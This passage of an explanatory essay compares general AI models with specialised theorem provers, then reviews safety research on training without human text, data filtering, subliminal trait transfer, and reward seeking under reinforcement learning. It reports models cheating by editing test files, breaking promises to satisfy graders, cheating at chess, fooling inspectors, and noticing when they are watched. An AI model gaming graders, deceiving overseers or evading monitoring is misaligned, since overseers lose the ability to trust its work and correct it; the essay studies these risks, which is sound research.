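| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% |

The AlphaProof Nexus team had used Gemini to choose conjectures that were good candidates for automated proving, so the selection should not have put their system at a disadvantage. General models cost an average of $6 to $10 per solved conjecture, and the team estimated roughly $10 for AlphaProof Nexus. However, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were two to three months newer than the Gemini model inside AlphaProof Nexus. Some of the Lean statements are probably mistranslated and unusually easy, but that would help both kinds of system.

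Moalla and colleagues removed the difference in age by using the same Gemini model in h1. On five open Erdős problems, h1 solved more than the full AlphaProof Nexus for less money. The sample is small, but a larger test on 100 research problems in Lean that already have solutions in ordinary language points the same way. AlphaProof had solved 50. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, matched that with a limit of less than $0.30 per problem and solved 64 with a limit of $4.89. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78. General models may have an unfair advantage on this test because their training text may include the published solutions. They could not have had that advantage on the OEIS conjectures, which were open when their training data ended.

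The evidence on continued gains is more mixed than the famous results suggest. On a random 100 of the OEIS conjectures, with a $200 limit for each, Claude Fable 5 settled 44%, only a few points more than the previous generation of models. Adamczewski found that each tenfold increase in spending adds about ten percentage points, with no sign of a ceiling. Newer models also do the same work for less money. On the 100 problems with known solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed a limit of $25 to solve 66, and GPT-5.6 Sol needed less than $9.

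It is harder to say whether formal training has reached its limit. By late 2026 the strongest Lean systems were mostly frameworks built around general models, so there is no recent specialised prover of comparable size to judge by.

### Why did general models pull ahead?

One explanation is that human text covers subjects that no generator can state. One example is the disproof of the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI gave two proofs, and one depends on lasagna modules, which Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich defined in a 2022 paper. These modules describe a four-dimensional space through surfaces inside it and the knots and links where those surfaces meet small balls. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) says that the proof follows a research programme Morrison helped to develop. The Riemann hypothesis is a similar case. The number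 theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

An AlphaGeometry-style system for four-dimensional topology would need a list of constructions and a deduction engine, and nobody has built either. A conjecturer that started from axioms would have to reinvent decades of theory before it could state a useful lemma. These are good reasons why purely synthetic training is absent from the record. They don't explain why general models beat AlphaProof, since both began with human text.

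More human text does not always help, either. Adamczewski gave the general models 476,000 mathematical papers to consult while they worked, and their scores did not improve. The OEIS conjectures are elementary, most have attracted little attention, and the models had probably trained on many of those papers already. Searching the literature therefore added little for problems of this type, but we can't tell from this result how well the models would have done if they had never trained on mathematical writing.

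Another explanation is that a model working in ordinary language doesn't have to wait for a formal library. *Formal Conjectures* needed 251 files of definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks to state its problems, and more than half of its statements are still in number theory and combinatorics. Lasagna modules rely on Khovanov homology, which people have only begun to formalize, so the proof that uses them has no Lean version yet. More than half of the October results appeared without a complete Lean proof. A prover that works only in Lean could have attempted few of these problems when general models solved them.

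This accounts for much of the difference in breadth, but general models also led on the OEIS conjectures, where Mathlib already has every definition the problems need. The obstacle has also become smaller. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends directly only on Mathlib, and the rest of its theory is in the 17 million new lines. OpenAI released a Lean version of its other Poincaré conjecture proof, which uses equations for magnetic monopoles.

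The remaining explanation, that general models had far more computing, holds for only some of the results, most clearly Navier–Stokes. AlphaProof Nexus and the general models used about the same amount of computing on each OEIS conjecture, and the average October result used about as much as AlphaProof Nexus did on an Erdős problem. Computing used during the search therefore can't explain the whole gap.

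The leading general models were almost certainly trained with far more computing power than AlphaProof, although their developers don't publish the amount. The comparisons above show that a strong general model no longer needs a specialised formal prover beside it. They can't show whether such a model's strength comes from human text, training on its own attempts, or size, because all three increased together.

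### Lean as a checker, people as a source

General models overtook the formal provers but did not replace Lean. In most of these results, Lean was used to check what the search had found and no longer to guide the search.

| Result | Source of the argument | Role of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 728 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Aristotle wrote the final proof in it |
| Erdős problem 1196 | Output from GPT-5.4 Pro suggested the method | Formalization afterwards |
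| AlphaProof Nexus | Sketches by Gemini, with AlphaProof filling gaps | Checked the work during the search |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI's unreleased model | 17 hours of formalization afterwards |
| October 2026 release | OpenAI's unreleased model | Complete proofs for 42% of problems |
| Riemann hypothesis | Claude, with months of guidance from Alpöge | The only published form of the proof |
| Four-dimensional Poincaré | OpenAI's system | Complete for one of the two proofs |

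The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, and their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the library was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, including Lean's own kernel and others written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

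Such care over the statement is necessary. When *Formal Conjectures* contained a version of the Poincaré conjecture that was missing an assumption, the model in h1 found a short disproof that had no bearing on the real conjecture. OpenAI avoided this problem with Navier–Stokes by using the statement already in *Formal Conjectures* and changing only details such as imports and notation.

People now also use Lean to establish priority. On the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes mathematicians using a Lean proof as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a form others can follow. Buckmaster held back one result because Lean had not yet verified it.

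People contributed to these results during the search as well as through the training text. The Navier–Stokes agents could read a copy of the internet, and OpenAI's researchers chose which versions of the problem to pose and when to move agents between problems, and passed ideas between groups. The amount of human-written text a general model draws on therefore keeps growing while it works.

This has led to a dispute about credit. Buckmaster and Alpöge had shown that the Euler equations can break down when an external force acts on the fluid, and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's solution to the full problem used a similar method, although the company said its model had solved the Euler problem by entirely different means. OpenAI acknowledges that rumours prompted its effort, but says that neither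 its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. It also says it's unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

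## Would a prover that never saw human text be safer?

General models took the lead in mathematics after training on vast amounts of human writing. Several years earlier, some AI safety researchers had argued that it is dangerous in itself for an AI to learn about people. If they are right, a prover such as AlphaGeometry, whose network never processed a sentence written by a person, has a safety advantage that its scores do not measure.

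### The case for keeping people out

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urge researchers to look for ways to build advanced AI without human models, meaning any representation of what people want, approve of or tend to do. Their main argument is about testing, and their example is a system that designs a city's public transport, with people inspecting its plans before using them. If the system has a model of what people approve of, it can produce plans that suit the inspectors instead of the passengers.

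Suppose that half of a system's plans are good and that good plans always pass inspection. If the system knows nothing about the inspectors, perhaps 10% of its bad plans pass by luck. A plan that passes is then good with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. If the system has learned what inspectors like, 80% of its bad plans might pass, and the probability falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or 56%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares by working through past exam papers, which makes the student's marks a worse measure of how well they know the subject.

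Even if a system knows nothing about people, developers who keep rebuilding it until its plans pass review are also selecting for plans that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker, because it acts only when developers change the system.

They also argue that a system that knows little about people would do less harm if something went wrong. Deceiving people, hiding activity from them and breaking into their computers are all easier with a good grasp of psychology. Programming mistakes would also be less dangerous. If a sign error makes a system pursue the opposite of its goal, the result is much worse when the goal is to satisfy human preferences than when it is to solve puzzles.

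Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a similar proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a network's internal workings, to make sure that it reasons about nothing else. Hubinger does not expect ignorance alone to be enough to make the model safe. The best possible solver of such problems would probably still come into conflict with people, because aims such as gaining resources serve almost any goal. A model that reasons only about its own problems could also create another model that reasons about more. However, the system would be much worse at tricking people. It might also be less likely to become an agent with goals of its own, since modelling agents such as people may encourage that.

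Both proposals are about models of people rather than human text, but Kumar and Garrabrant say that an AI trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to develop such models than one trained on text and video that people made. AlphaGeometry's random diagrams are a very simple world of that kind. AlphaProof's corpus of code and mathematical writing falls between a computer-generated world and general human text and video, since a textbook proof reveals little about human psychology. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them.

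### When a program does the inspecting

Theorem proving is unusual because the inspector can be a program. Lean's kernel accepts almost no bad proofs, whatever the prover knows about people. If the inspector in the transport example were as reliable, almost no bad plans from either system would pass, and approval would be equally good evidence for both. A Lean proof by Claude is therefore as trustworthy as one by a prover that never processed any English.

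People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended, and many general models write proofs in ordinary language, where the argument about testing applies in full. DeepSeekMath-V2, for example, was trained against a grader that had learned from mathematicians' marks, so its proofs could in principle come to contain the kinds of errors that graders miss. AlphaGeometry's proofs can also contain gaps, as one of its published solutions did, but it had not learned what a reader is likely to overlook, so it could not tailor its errors to escape notice.

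### Removing knowledge from the training text

If ignorance protects people, it matters whether developers can produce it and whether it lasts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on a different kind of dangerous knowledge, the biology relevant to weapons. They wanted language models that knew little about it but were otherwise normal.

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. Their filter works in two stages. A program first checks each document for at least two terms from a list of technical words, and more than 90% of the text passes without further checks. A small classifier, trained on documents labelled by experts, then identifies which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the models. In the strictest version, they skipped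 the classifier and removed every document flagged by the word list, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

They measured the remaining knowledge with a public multiple-choice test. They first had to repair it, because a model that always picks the longest answer scores 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. On a version in which the models could not compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities showed no loss.

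The filtered models also stayed largely ignorant when O'Brien and colleagues trained them on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material over 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. However, the filtered models answered well when the question came with a passage that contained the answer. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, largely prevented this. No combination of defences worked when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

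This is good evidence that a model lacks specific knowledge when its training text lacks it, but the result is harder to apply to knowledge of people. Facts about viruses appear in a small share of documents, which a filter can find. Almost every novel, email and forum argument contains something about how people think, so a filter that removed it all would leave very little for a general model to learn from. A prover that starts with synthetic theorems avoids this difficulty because it has nothing to filter out.

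The weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found with supplied passages does carry over. A prover without knowledge of people would lose that protection if its developers let it search the internet or talk to users. The kind of access that the Navier–Stokes agents had would expose it to human text, which it could use if it learned to read.

### Does human writing teach bad conduct?

Another premise is that human text can shape a model's character, not only its knowledge. People's writing contains lies, threats and stories about machines that turn on their makers, and a model that learns to continue such text may learn to behave that way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested part of this idea by changing only what models learned about AI.

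They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained one on ordinary text and another on the same text without documents that discuss AI or portray intelligent machines negatively, which were about 9% of the pretraining documents. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus synthetic stories, articles and papers, which made up about 1% of their training. The synthetic text showed AI systems facing serious choices and behaving badly for one model, and behaving well for the other.

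Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers an AI two actions, one of which would help it gain power, deceive its developers or avoid shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in about two-thirds of the questions. The rest tested whether the effect spread to new situations.

| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, new situations |
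|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI reduced the misaligned choices, which supports the premise. Adding good examples reduced them far more, and still helped after all the models had the same further training. When a prompt then asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained with good examples made misaligned choices in 9% of the covered situations, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, after this training the model with added bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to represent bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

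The experiment has several weaknesses. Every question has two answers, so guessing would give 50%, and the ordinary model's 45% may reflect confusion as much as bad character. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once and did not use reinforcement learning. The models chose between written options but never acted on a choice.

O'Brien and colleagues had already noticed that filtering works better for some purposes than others. Models trained on text without toxic content are sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies than models trained on unfiltered text, possibly because a model needs to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering prevents a model from learning precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

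These results are weak evidence about a prover trained without any human text. The questions are in English and ask what an AI assistant would do. AlphaGeometry's vocabulary is too small for it to read them, and it has never learned what an assistant is, so it has no tendency to choose well or badly. The results are more relevant to a compromise in which developers train a general model on human text but remove the worst of it. Kumar and Garrabrant advised developers either to model people very well or to avoid modeling them altogether. In this experiment, a partly ignorant model did behave worse than one that had seen many examples of good conduct.

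Developers may still want to remove one kind of text, detailed descriptions of how people monitor a model's reasoning. Tice and colleagues note that these could help the model work out when someone is watching, which is close to Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about systems that model their overseers. Filtering also seems to work best on precise, technical knowledge like this.

### Tests without published solutions

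Avoiding human text also makes test results easier to interpret. When a model solves a problem whose solution is on the internet, it is hard to tell whether it reasoned or remembered the solution. Trinh and colleagues raised this problem about GPT-4, which produced no correct full proofs for their 30 olympiad problems. They said that even a better score would not have been comparable with AlphaGeometry's, because GPT-4's training text may have included the published solutions.

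They could rule this out for their own system because every synthetic theorem is in the same narrow language, and a program can compare it with the test problems. Ordinary text is harder to check this way, since a solution may appear in any language, in different notation or as a passing remark in a forum. AlphaProof's pretraining corpus may have contained such solutions.

Contamination matters for safety because developers decide how much caution a model needs partly from tests of its abilities. It usually makes a model look more capable than it is, which would lead to too much caution, but it also makes trends in ability harder to track. A network trained without human text avoids this problem. General models can avoid it too, if people test them on new contests or open problems.

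### What a system can put out

AlphaGeometry has never threatened anyone, partly because its training data contained nothing about people and partly because it is confined. Its language model can only propose constructions, and its symbolic engine ignores anything it cannot interpret. The system cannot send a message, run a program of its own or affect anything beyond a geometry problem.

One comparison by Trinh and colleagues helps separate the two reasons, although they ran it for another purpose. They replaced AlphaGeometry's language model with GPT-4, using detailed instructions and examples to make it write constructions in the engine's grammar. GPT-4's training on a great deal of human writing had given it far more information about people than AlphaGeometry had, but it couldn't use that information to influence anyone because the engine accepted only points to add to a diagram.

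A system's scope and the origin of its data are therefore separate questions, and they give four combinations.

| | Human text in training | No human text in training |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | AlphaProof; the AlphaGeometry2 models that trained on human mathematics first | AlphaGeometry; Minimo |
| General scope | Claude, GPT and Gemini models; SU-01 | No system of comparable ability |

AlphaProof belongs in the left column because of its pretraining, even though it later learned mostly from its own proofs. It can output a wider range of things than AlphaGeometry, since its tactics are written in a programming language, and Lean code can run while Lean checks a file. This is one reason to isolate the checking of unreviewed AI proofs, as Lean's developers advise. AlphaProof is still far more confined than a general model that can browse, write programs and talk to people.

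For narrow systems, the origin of the training data makes little difference to safety. AlphaGeometry2's models could only suggest points, whether or not they had trained on human mathematics. Human text matters much more for general systems, which could use what they know about people. But no general system has been trained without human text, so the claim that such a system would be safer is untested where it matters most. STEM AI would fall between the two, because a system that designs molecules or machines affects the world through what people build from its designs.

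### Data that a language model wrote

"Synthetic data" can come from a program that follows fixed rules or from a trained language model. AlphaGeometry's engine is a fixed-rule program with no learned weights, so its data reflects only the choices people made when they wrote its rules. A language model has learned from human text, and the data it generates can pass some of what it learned to another model, even when that data looks harmless.

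Alex Cloud and co-workers demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment:

1. The researchers give a model, the teacher, a prompt that says it loves a particular animal, such as cats.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982", and keep only data that never mentions the animal.
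3. They train another model, the student, on the numbers alone.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it sometimes names the teacher's.

The effect depended on the student and teacher being copies of the same base model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) reported that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and co-workers offered a mathematical explanation. A teacher is its base model plus a small change to the weights. When a student starts from the same base weights and learns to reproduce the teacher's output on any subject, each training step tends to move it in the direction of that change, so it picks up some of the teacher's other traits.

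Dubiński and colleagues found that more than simple preferences can pass between copies of the same base model. In one experiment, they adjusted a teacher's internal activity so that it always tried to cheat at a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. The teacher then wrote 100,000 number sequences. A student trained on them tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training. In another experiment, a teacher learned to count letters accurately and then answered unrelated questions. Training a student on those answers raised its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

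The strength of the effect varied with the method. In the chess experiment, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the numbers themselves. Dubiński and colleagues chose these tasks as stand-ins for more serious traits, such as reward seeking, which are hard to create and measure reliably.

Recent work suggests that transfer does not strictly require both models to share a base. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small open models in which they could separately vary the starting weights, the order of the training data and the corpus. Some transfer occurred under every condition, even between models with different architectures, but it was usually much weaker than between models with a shared base.

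| Teacher and student (hard-label training on numbers) | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, with different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal, compared with a student taught by an unbiased teacher. Tang and colleagues looked for any transfer across many training settings, so the rarer cases do not describe a typical training run.

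Other researchers found a similar gap between models of a practical size. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers after training on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher. A Llama student trained on the same sequences named cats in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models. These results suggest that strong transfer through numbers requires a shared base model, though some transfer can occur without one.

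Filtering is a poor defence because the signal need not be in anything a reader would notice. Tang and colleagues took numbers generated by a biased teacher model and drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies. These random sequences still passed on 40 to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models, so the order of the numbers must matter more in OLMo.

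The risk of picking up another model's hidden traits differs between provers. AlphaGeometry had no teacher, since its data came from an engine. Gemini wrote most of AlphaProof's problem statements, but AlphaProof had a different base model and did not learn its tactics from Gemini, so it probably picked up few of Gemini's traits. SU-01 is more exposed because it learned to imitate a DeepSeek model's solutions. That model is much larger and cannot have the same base, which should limit the transfer. But the solutions are in prose, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites a 2026 experiment in which hidden influences crossed between model families through ordinary language. The experiments on simple preferences don't show how much a prover would pick up from worked solutions.

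The risk is greatest when a developer has one model write training data for another copy of the same base model, which is convenient for any laboratory that builds its own models. In that case, it is no reassurance that the data is synthetic, because the model that wrote the proofs learned from human text and may also have acquired habits of its own.

### Would a safer prover be any use?

The practical objection is that a text-free prover would perform worse than general models. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged in 2019 that modelling people might be the best way to perform well. The results of 2026 strengthen this worry, since general models now beat specialised systems even at mathematics, where human psychology should matter least. If only one developer gave up human text, people would use the stronger models anyway, and the safer prover would do little to reduce the overall danger.

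Hubinger replies that STEM AI could bring enormous economic benefits and cures for major diseases by solving purely scientific problems, such as how proteins fold or how to build tiny machines. If people mainly want advanced AI for such benefits, a system that can only do science may be good enough. It might even give its developers a large enough lead to spend more time making other kinds of AI safe.

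This reply works only if the system is competitive within science, which Hubinger treated as an open question in 2020. The 2026 results do not settle it, because nobody has trained a text-free prover with nearly as much computing power as the leading general models use. In plane geometry, AlphaGeometry2's models ended up with the same score with and without human text. In most other subjects, nobody knows how to generate enough useful theorems without human help, and a developer would have to solve that problem before the safety advantage could matter.

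Even a competitive text-free prover might not do much good. Kumar and Garrabrant use theorem proving as their example of a task that AI can do without human models but that does not obviously lead to a better future. Someone still has to decide which theorems matter and what to do with them. Hubinger adds that STEM AI could not help with alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, because its safety depends on never thinking about people. It might speed up the technology needed to build more powerful AI without making that AI any safer. Developers could use it for projects that might help, such as simulating a human brain, but Hubinger is unsure whether this would be possible or useful.

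Keeping a model ignorant of people also rules out some ways of supervising it. If people read the model's reasoning and reward the parts they approve of, it learns something about what they approve of. A developer who wants to keep all information about people out of training must therefore rely on checks by programs such as Lean and on tools that inspect the network from outside.

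## Does training on self-generated experience create risks of its own?

A prover trained by reinforcement learning can learn to pursue the reward itself, even if its training includes no human text. AlphaGeometry avoids this risk because it was trained without rewards. AlphaProof, STP, SU-01 and the leading general models all went through reinforcement learning, so the risk applies to them regardless of the text they were trained on beforehand.

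### Seeking reward and cheating for it

Reward seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines reward hacking as taking actions that the designers did not intend but that lead to high reward. A reward seeker reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on the answer. A boat-racing program hacked its reward by spinning in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a reward seeker might consider faking a test result, reason that the grader would probably notice, and solve the task properly. It behaves as intended, but it would have no reason to do so without the grader.

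Observers can't identify a reward seeker while the grader rewards exactly what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about their grader and measured whether their behaviour changed too:

1. They described a world in which the grader wants one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
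2. A language model expanded each authority's side of the story into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents state what each authority prefers and never show an AI acting on it, so the tested model has no behaviour to copy.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks.

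For a behaviour f, the basic measure is the share of attempts showing f when the grader favours it and the other authority doesn't, minus the share when their preferences are swapped. A model scores 1 if it always follows the grader, −1 if it always follows the other authority, and 0 if it ignores both. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might recognise the test and change its behaviour. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected alignment test results.

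Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a training run of a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and then either break the promise or leave a coding task unfinished.

| Stage of o3's RL | Broken promises when the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty | Gap, in points |
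|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The gap also widened on a task that tempts the model to falsify reports. On harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the grader's influence grew relative to each of three rival authorities. The model's preferences among the rivals hardly changed, so RL had not simply made it more responsive to instructions in general.

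The rise was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. All the evidence of a rise comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result and did not find the effect. The replication used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL. As Højmark and colleagues had warned, a null result is hard to interpret because the documents may have failed to implant the belief. Two runs with different outcomes are also too few to show how often RL has this effect.

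Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with RL on coding tasks. Both learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their code. In one coding-style test, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points in a model built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in one built on Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the models' cheating methods, so learning one kind of cheating seems to have made the models more sensitive to graders in general.

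### What varied training does

RL strengthens whatever successful attempts have in common, including features that the reward ignores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average value of a trait. In the equation's simplest form, a trait becomes more common if it is positively correlated with success.

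Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and four succeed. It restates the goal in three of the successes and one of the failures. The covariance between restating the goal and succeeding is 3/8 − (1/2 × 1/2) = 0.125, so training makes restating the goal more common even if doing so did not contribute to the successes. A trait that appears in no attempt cannot become more or less common this way.

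A model's habits before RL are therefore an incomplete guide to its later ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose behaviour after fine-tuning was informative about its behaviour after RL, although the frequency of some behaviours changed dramatically. Combining a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward gave better predictions. A similar equation, with one constant fitted to a single run, predicted the gains in reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

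Reward seeking has an unusual advantage under this kind of selection because it can work wherever there is a grader. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common. Under this framework, making training more varied while keeping the same computing budget favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

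Suppose training lasts 1,000 steps, and each step in which a strategy helps multiplies its frequency, relative to everything else, by 1.02. Suppose also that a trick that works in one environment initially appears in 1% of attempts there, while reward seeking initially appears in one attempt in a million.

- With a single environment, both strategies help at every step, so the trick stays 10,000 times as common as reward seeking.
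- With 100 environments that get equal time, the trick helps in only 10 steps, which raises its relative frequency by 22%. Reward seeking helps in all 1,000 steps, which multiplies its relative frequency by about 400 million, so it becomes the dominant strategy.

In real training, a strategy may help in some environments and do harm in others, and thinking about the grader takes longer than following a simple habit. *Physics of RL* explores this trade-off in a toy model, where reward seeking can start out rarer and still dominate if training is varied enough. For each tenfold drop in its starting probability, variety must increase by a roughly constant factor for it to dominate.

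### What this implies for a narrow prover

These experiments and models are about language models in general, so applying them to a prover such as AlphaProof is an inference. Three features of AlphaProof's main training phase suggest a lower risk of reward seeking.

AlphaProof practised on 80 million statements from many subjects, all in one environment where Lean judged them by the same rules, so studying the grader had no advantage over learning to prove theorems. Its outputs were also limited to tactics, which leave little room for reasoning about a grader. This second argument is weaker, because a network could represent something internally that its outputs never show.

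A prover also has little to gain by aiming for Lean's acceptance instead of a valid proof, because both aims lead to the same tactics almost every time. They lead to different tactics only when the prover can exploit a faulty statement or a flaw in its checker.

These protections don't depend on avoiding human text, since AlphaProof had them despite being pretrained on a large amount of it. A general model that practises in Lean as one of hundreds of environments lacks them, because the other environments supply the variety that may favour reward seeking. Model graders also weaken the third protection. A proof writer trained against DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier, for example, can be rewarded for a wrong proof that convinces the verifier.

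A model can also exploit a flawed reward without reward seeking. The conjecturer that joined many claims with "or" exploited its reward for difficulty, but nothing suggests that it reasoned about being scored.

### Absolute Zero and one alarming sentence

*Absolute Zero* (2025) tested self-generated practice in a general model. Its system starts with a pretrained language model and, apart from one trivial example program, has no set problems to train on. The model writes small Python programs and makes puzzles from them. Each puzzle hides one part of a program, its input and its output. If the program reverses a list, the input is [1, 2, 3] and the output is [3, 2, 1], the model may have to do one of three things:

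- predict the output from the program and the input;
- find an input that gives the output;
- write the program from several examples of inputs and outputs.

A Python interpreter runs each proposed program to check that it works, avoids forbidden operations and always gives the same result. It later checks the solutions too. The model earns one reward for solving puzzles and another for proposing them. The reward for proposing a puzzle is 1 minus the share of attempts that solve it, or zero if none do, so a puzzle solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. STP's rule for conjectures is similar, but uses Lean instead of Python.

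The method improved mathematical skill even though the models practised only on code puzzles. Average scores on mathematics tests rose by 10.9 points for a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 15.2 points for a version specialised in code. Code models trained with ordinary RL on coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

The developers also reported an "uh-oh moment" in a version built on Meta's Llama 3.1. While designing a puzzle, the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They concluded that this kind of self-play still needs oversight.

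This example is weak evidence that self-play makes models hostile. The model was writing a puzzle that would be hard to solve, so outsmarting the solver was close to its assigned job. The sentence came from one selected transcript and led to no harmful action. Measuring how often such sentences appear before and after self-play, across many runs, would be more useful.

The example is even weaker as an argument about avoiding human text. Llama had learned English and its ideas about clever machines during pretraining, so "zero data" applied only to its later practice. The developers could notice the sentence because the model reasoned in English. A system that had never processed human writing could have a similar aim without leaving a comparable trace.

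### Learning from experience alone

Some researchers want to remove the pretraining too. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, argue that AI has relied on human data for long enough and that the next generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience. They present AlphaProof as an early example because it generated far more proofs than the human ones it started from.

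Silver and Sutton also argue that language models gave up too much of classical reinforcement learning, replacing the system's own estimates of long-term value with people's preferences and much of its exploration with human data. They want rewards that come from measurable effects in the world. For example, an agent that helps someone get fit might earn rewards based on heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

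Silver then founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, to pursue this idea. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the announcement from its investor Sequoia Capital, Huang and Lin describe the goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, without pretraining. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, announced an investment in the company in April. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, Kahn (2026) reported in September that the company had hired senior people from Google DeepMind, the AI company InstaDeep and the venture firm Flying Fish. No general system trained without human text exists yet, but the company will have built one if it succeeds.

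Sutton has co-founded a separate company, Oak Lab, with Khurram Javed. Both reject synthetic data as "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They hold that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep learning from the world itself. Their argument applies to machine-made data as well as human data, but it is weaker in mathematics, because a proof that Lean's kernel accepts is a real proof, not a simplified simulation of one.

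Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents trained on their own experience bring new risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own leave people fewer chances to intervene, and systems that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They also see safety benefits, since an agent that keeps learning could notice when its behaviour worries people and adjust, and developers could correct a badly chosen reward over time.

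The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that this leaves a technical alignment problem unsolved. If the reward depends on whether people appear satisfied, a capable agent can earn it by deceiving them. Correcting the reward works only as long as people notice the problem and can still change the reward. Byrnes thinks the result is the same whether the agent reasons explicitly about reward or simply finds ruthless behaviour natural.

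Byrnes is less concerned about dishonesty in models such as o3, because developers can probably reduce it with ordinary changes to training. Those models get most of their tendencies from pretraining on human text and some from RL. In the systems that Silver and Sutton propose, nearly all tendencies would come from RL, so there would be much less to counteract a flaw in the reward.

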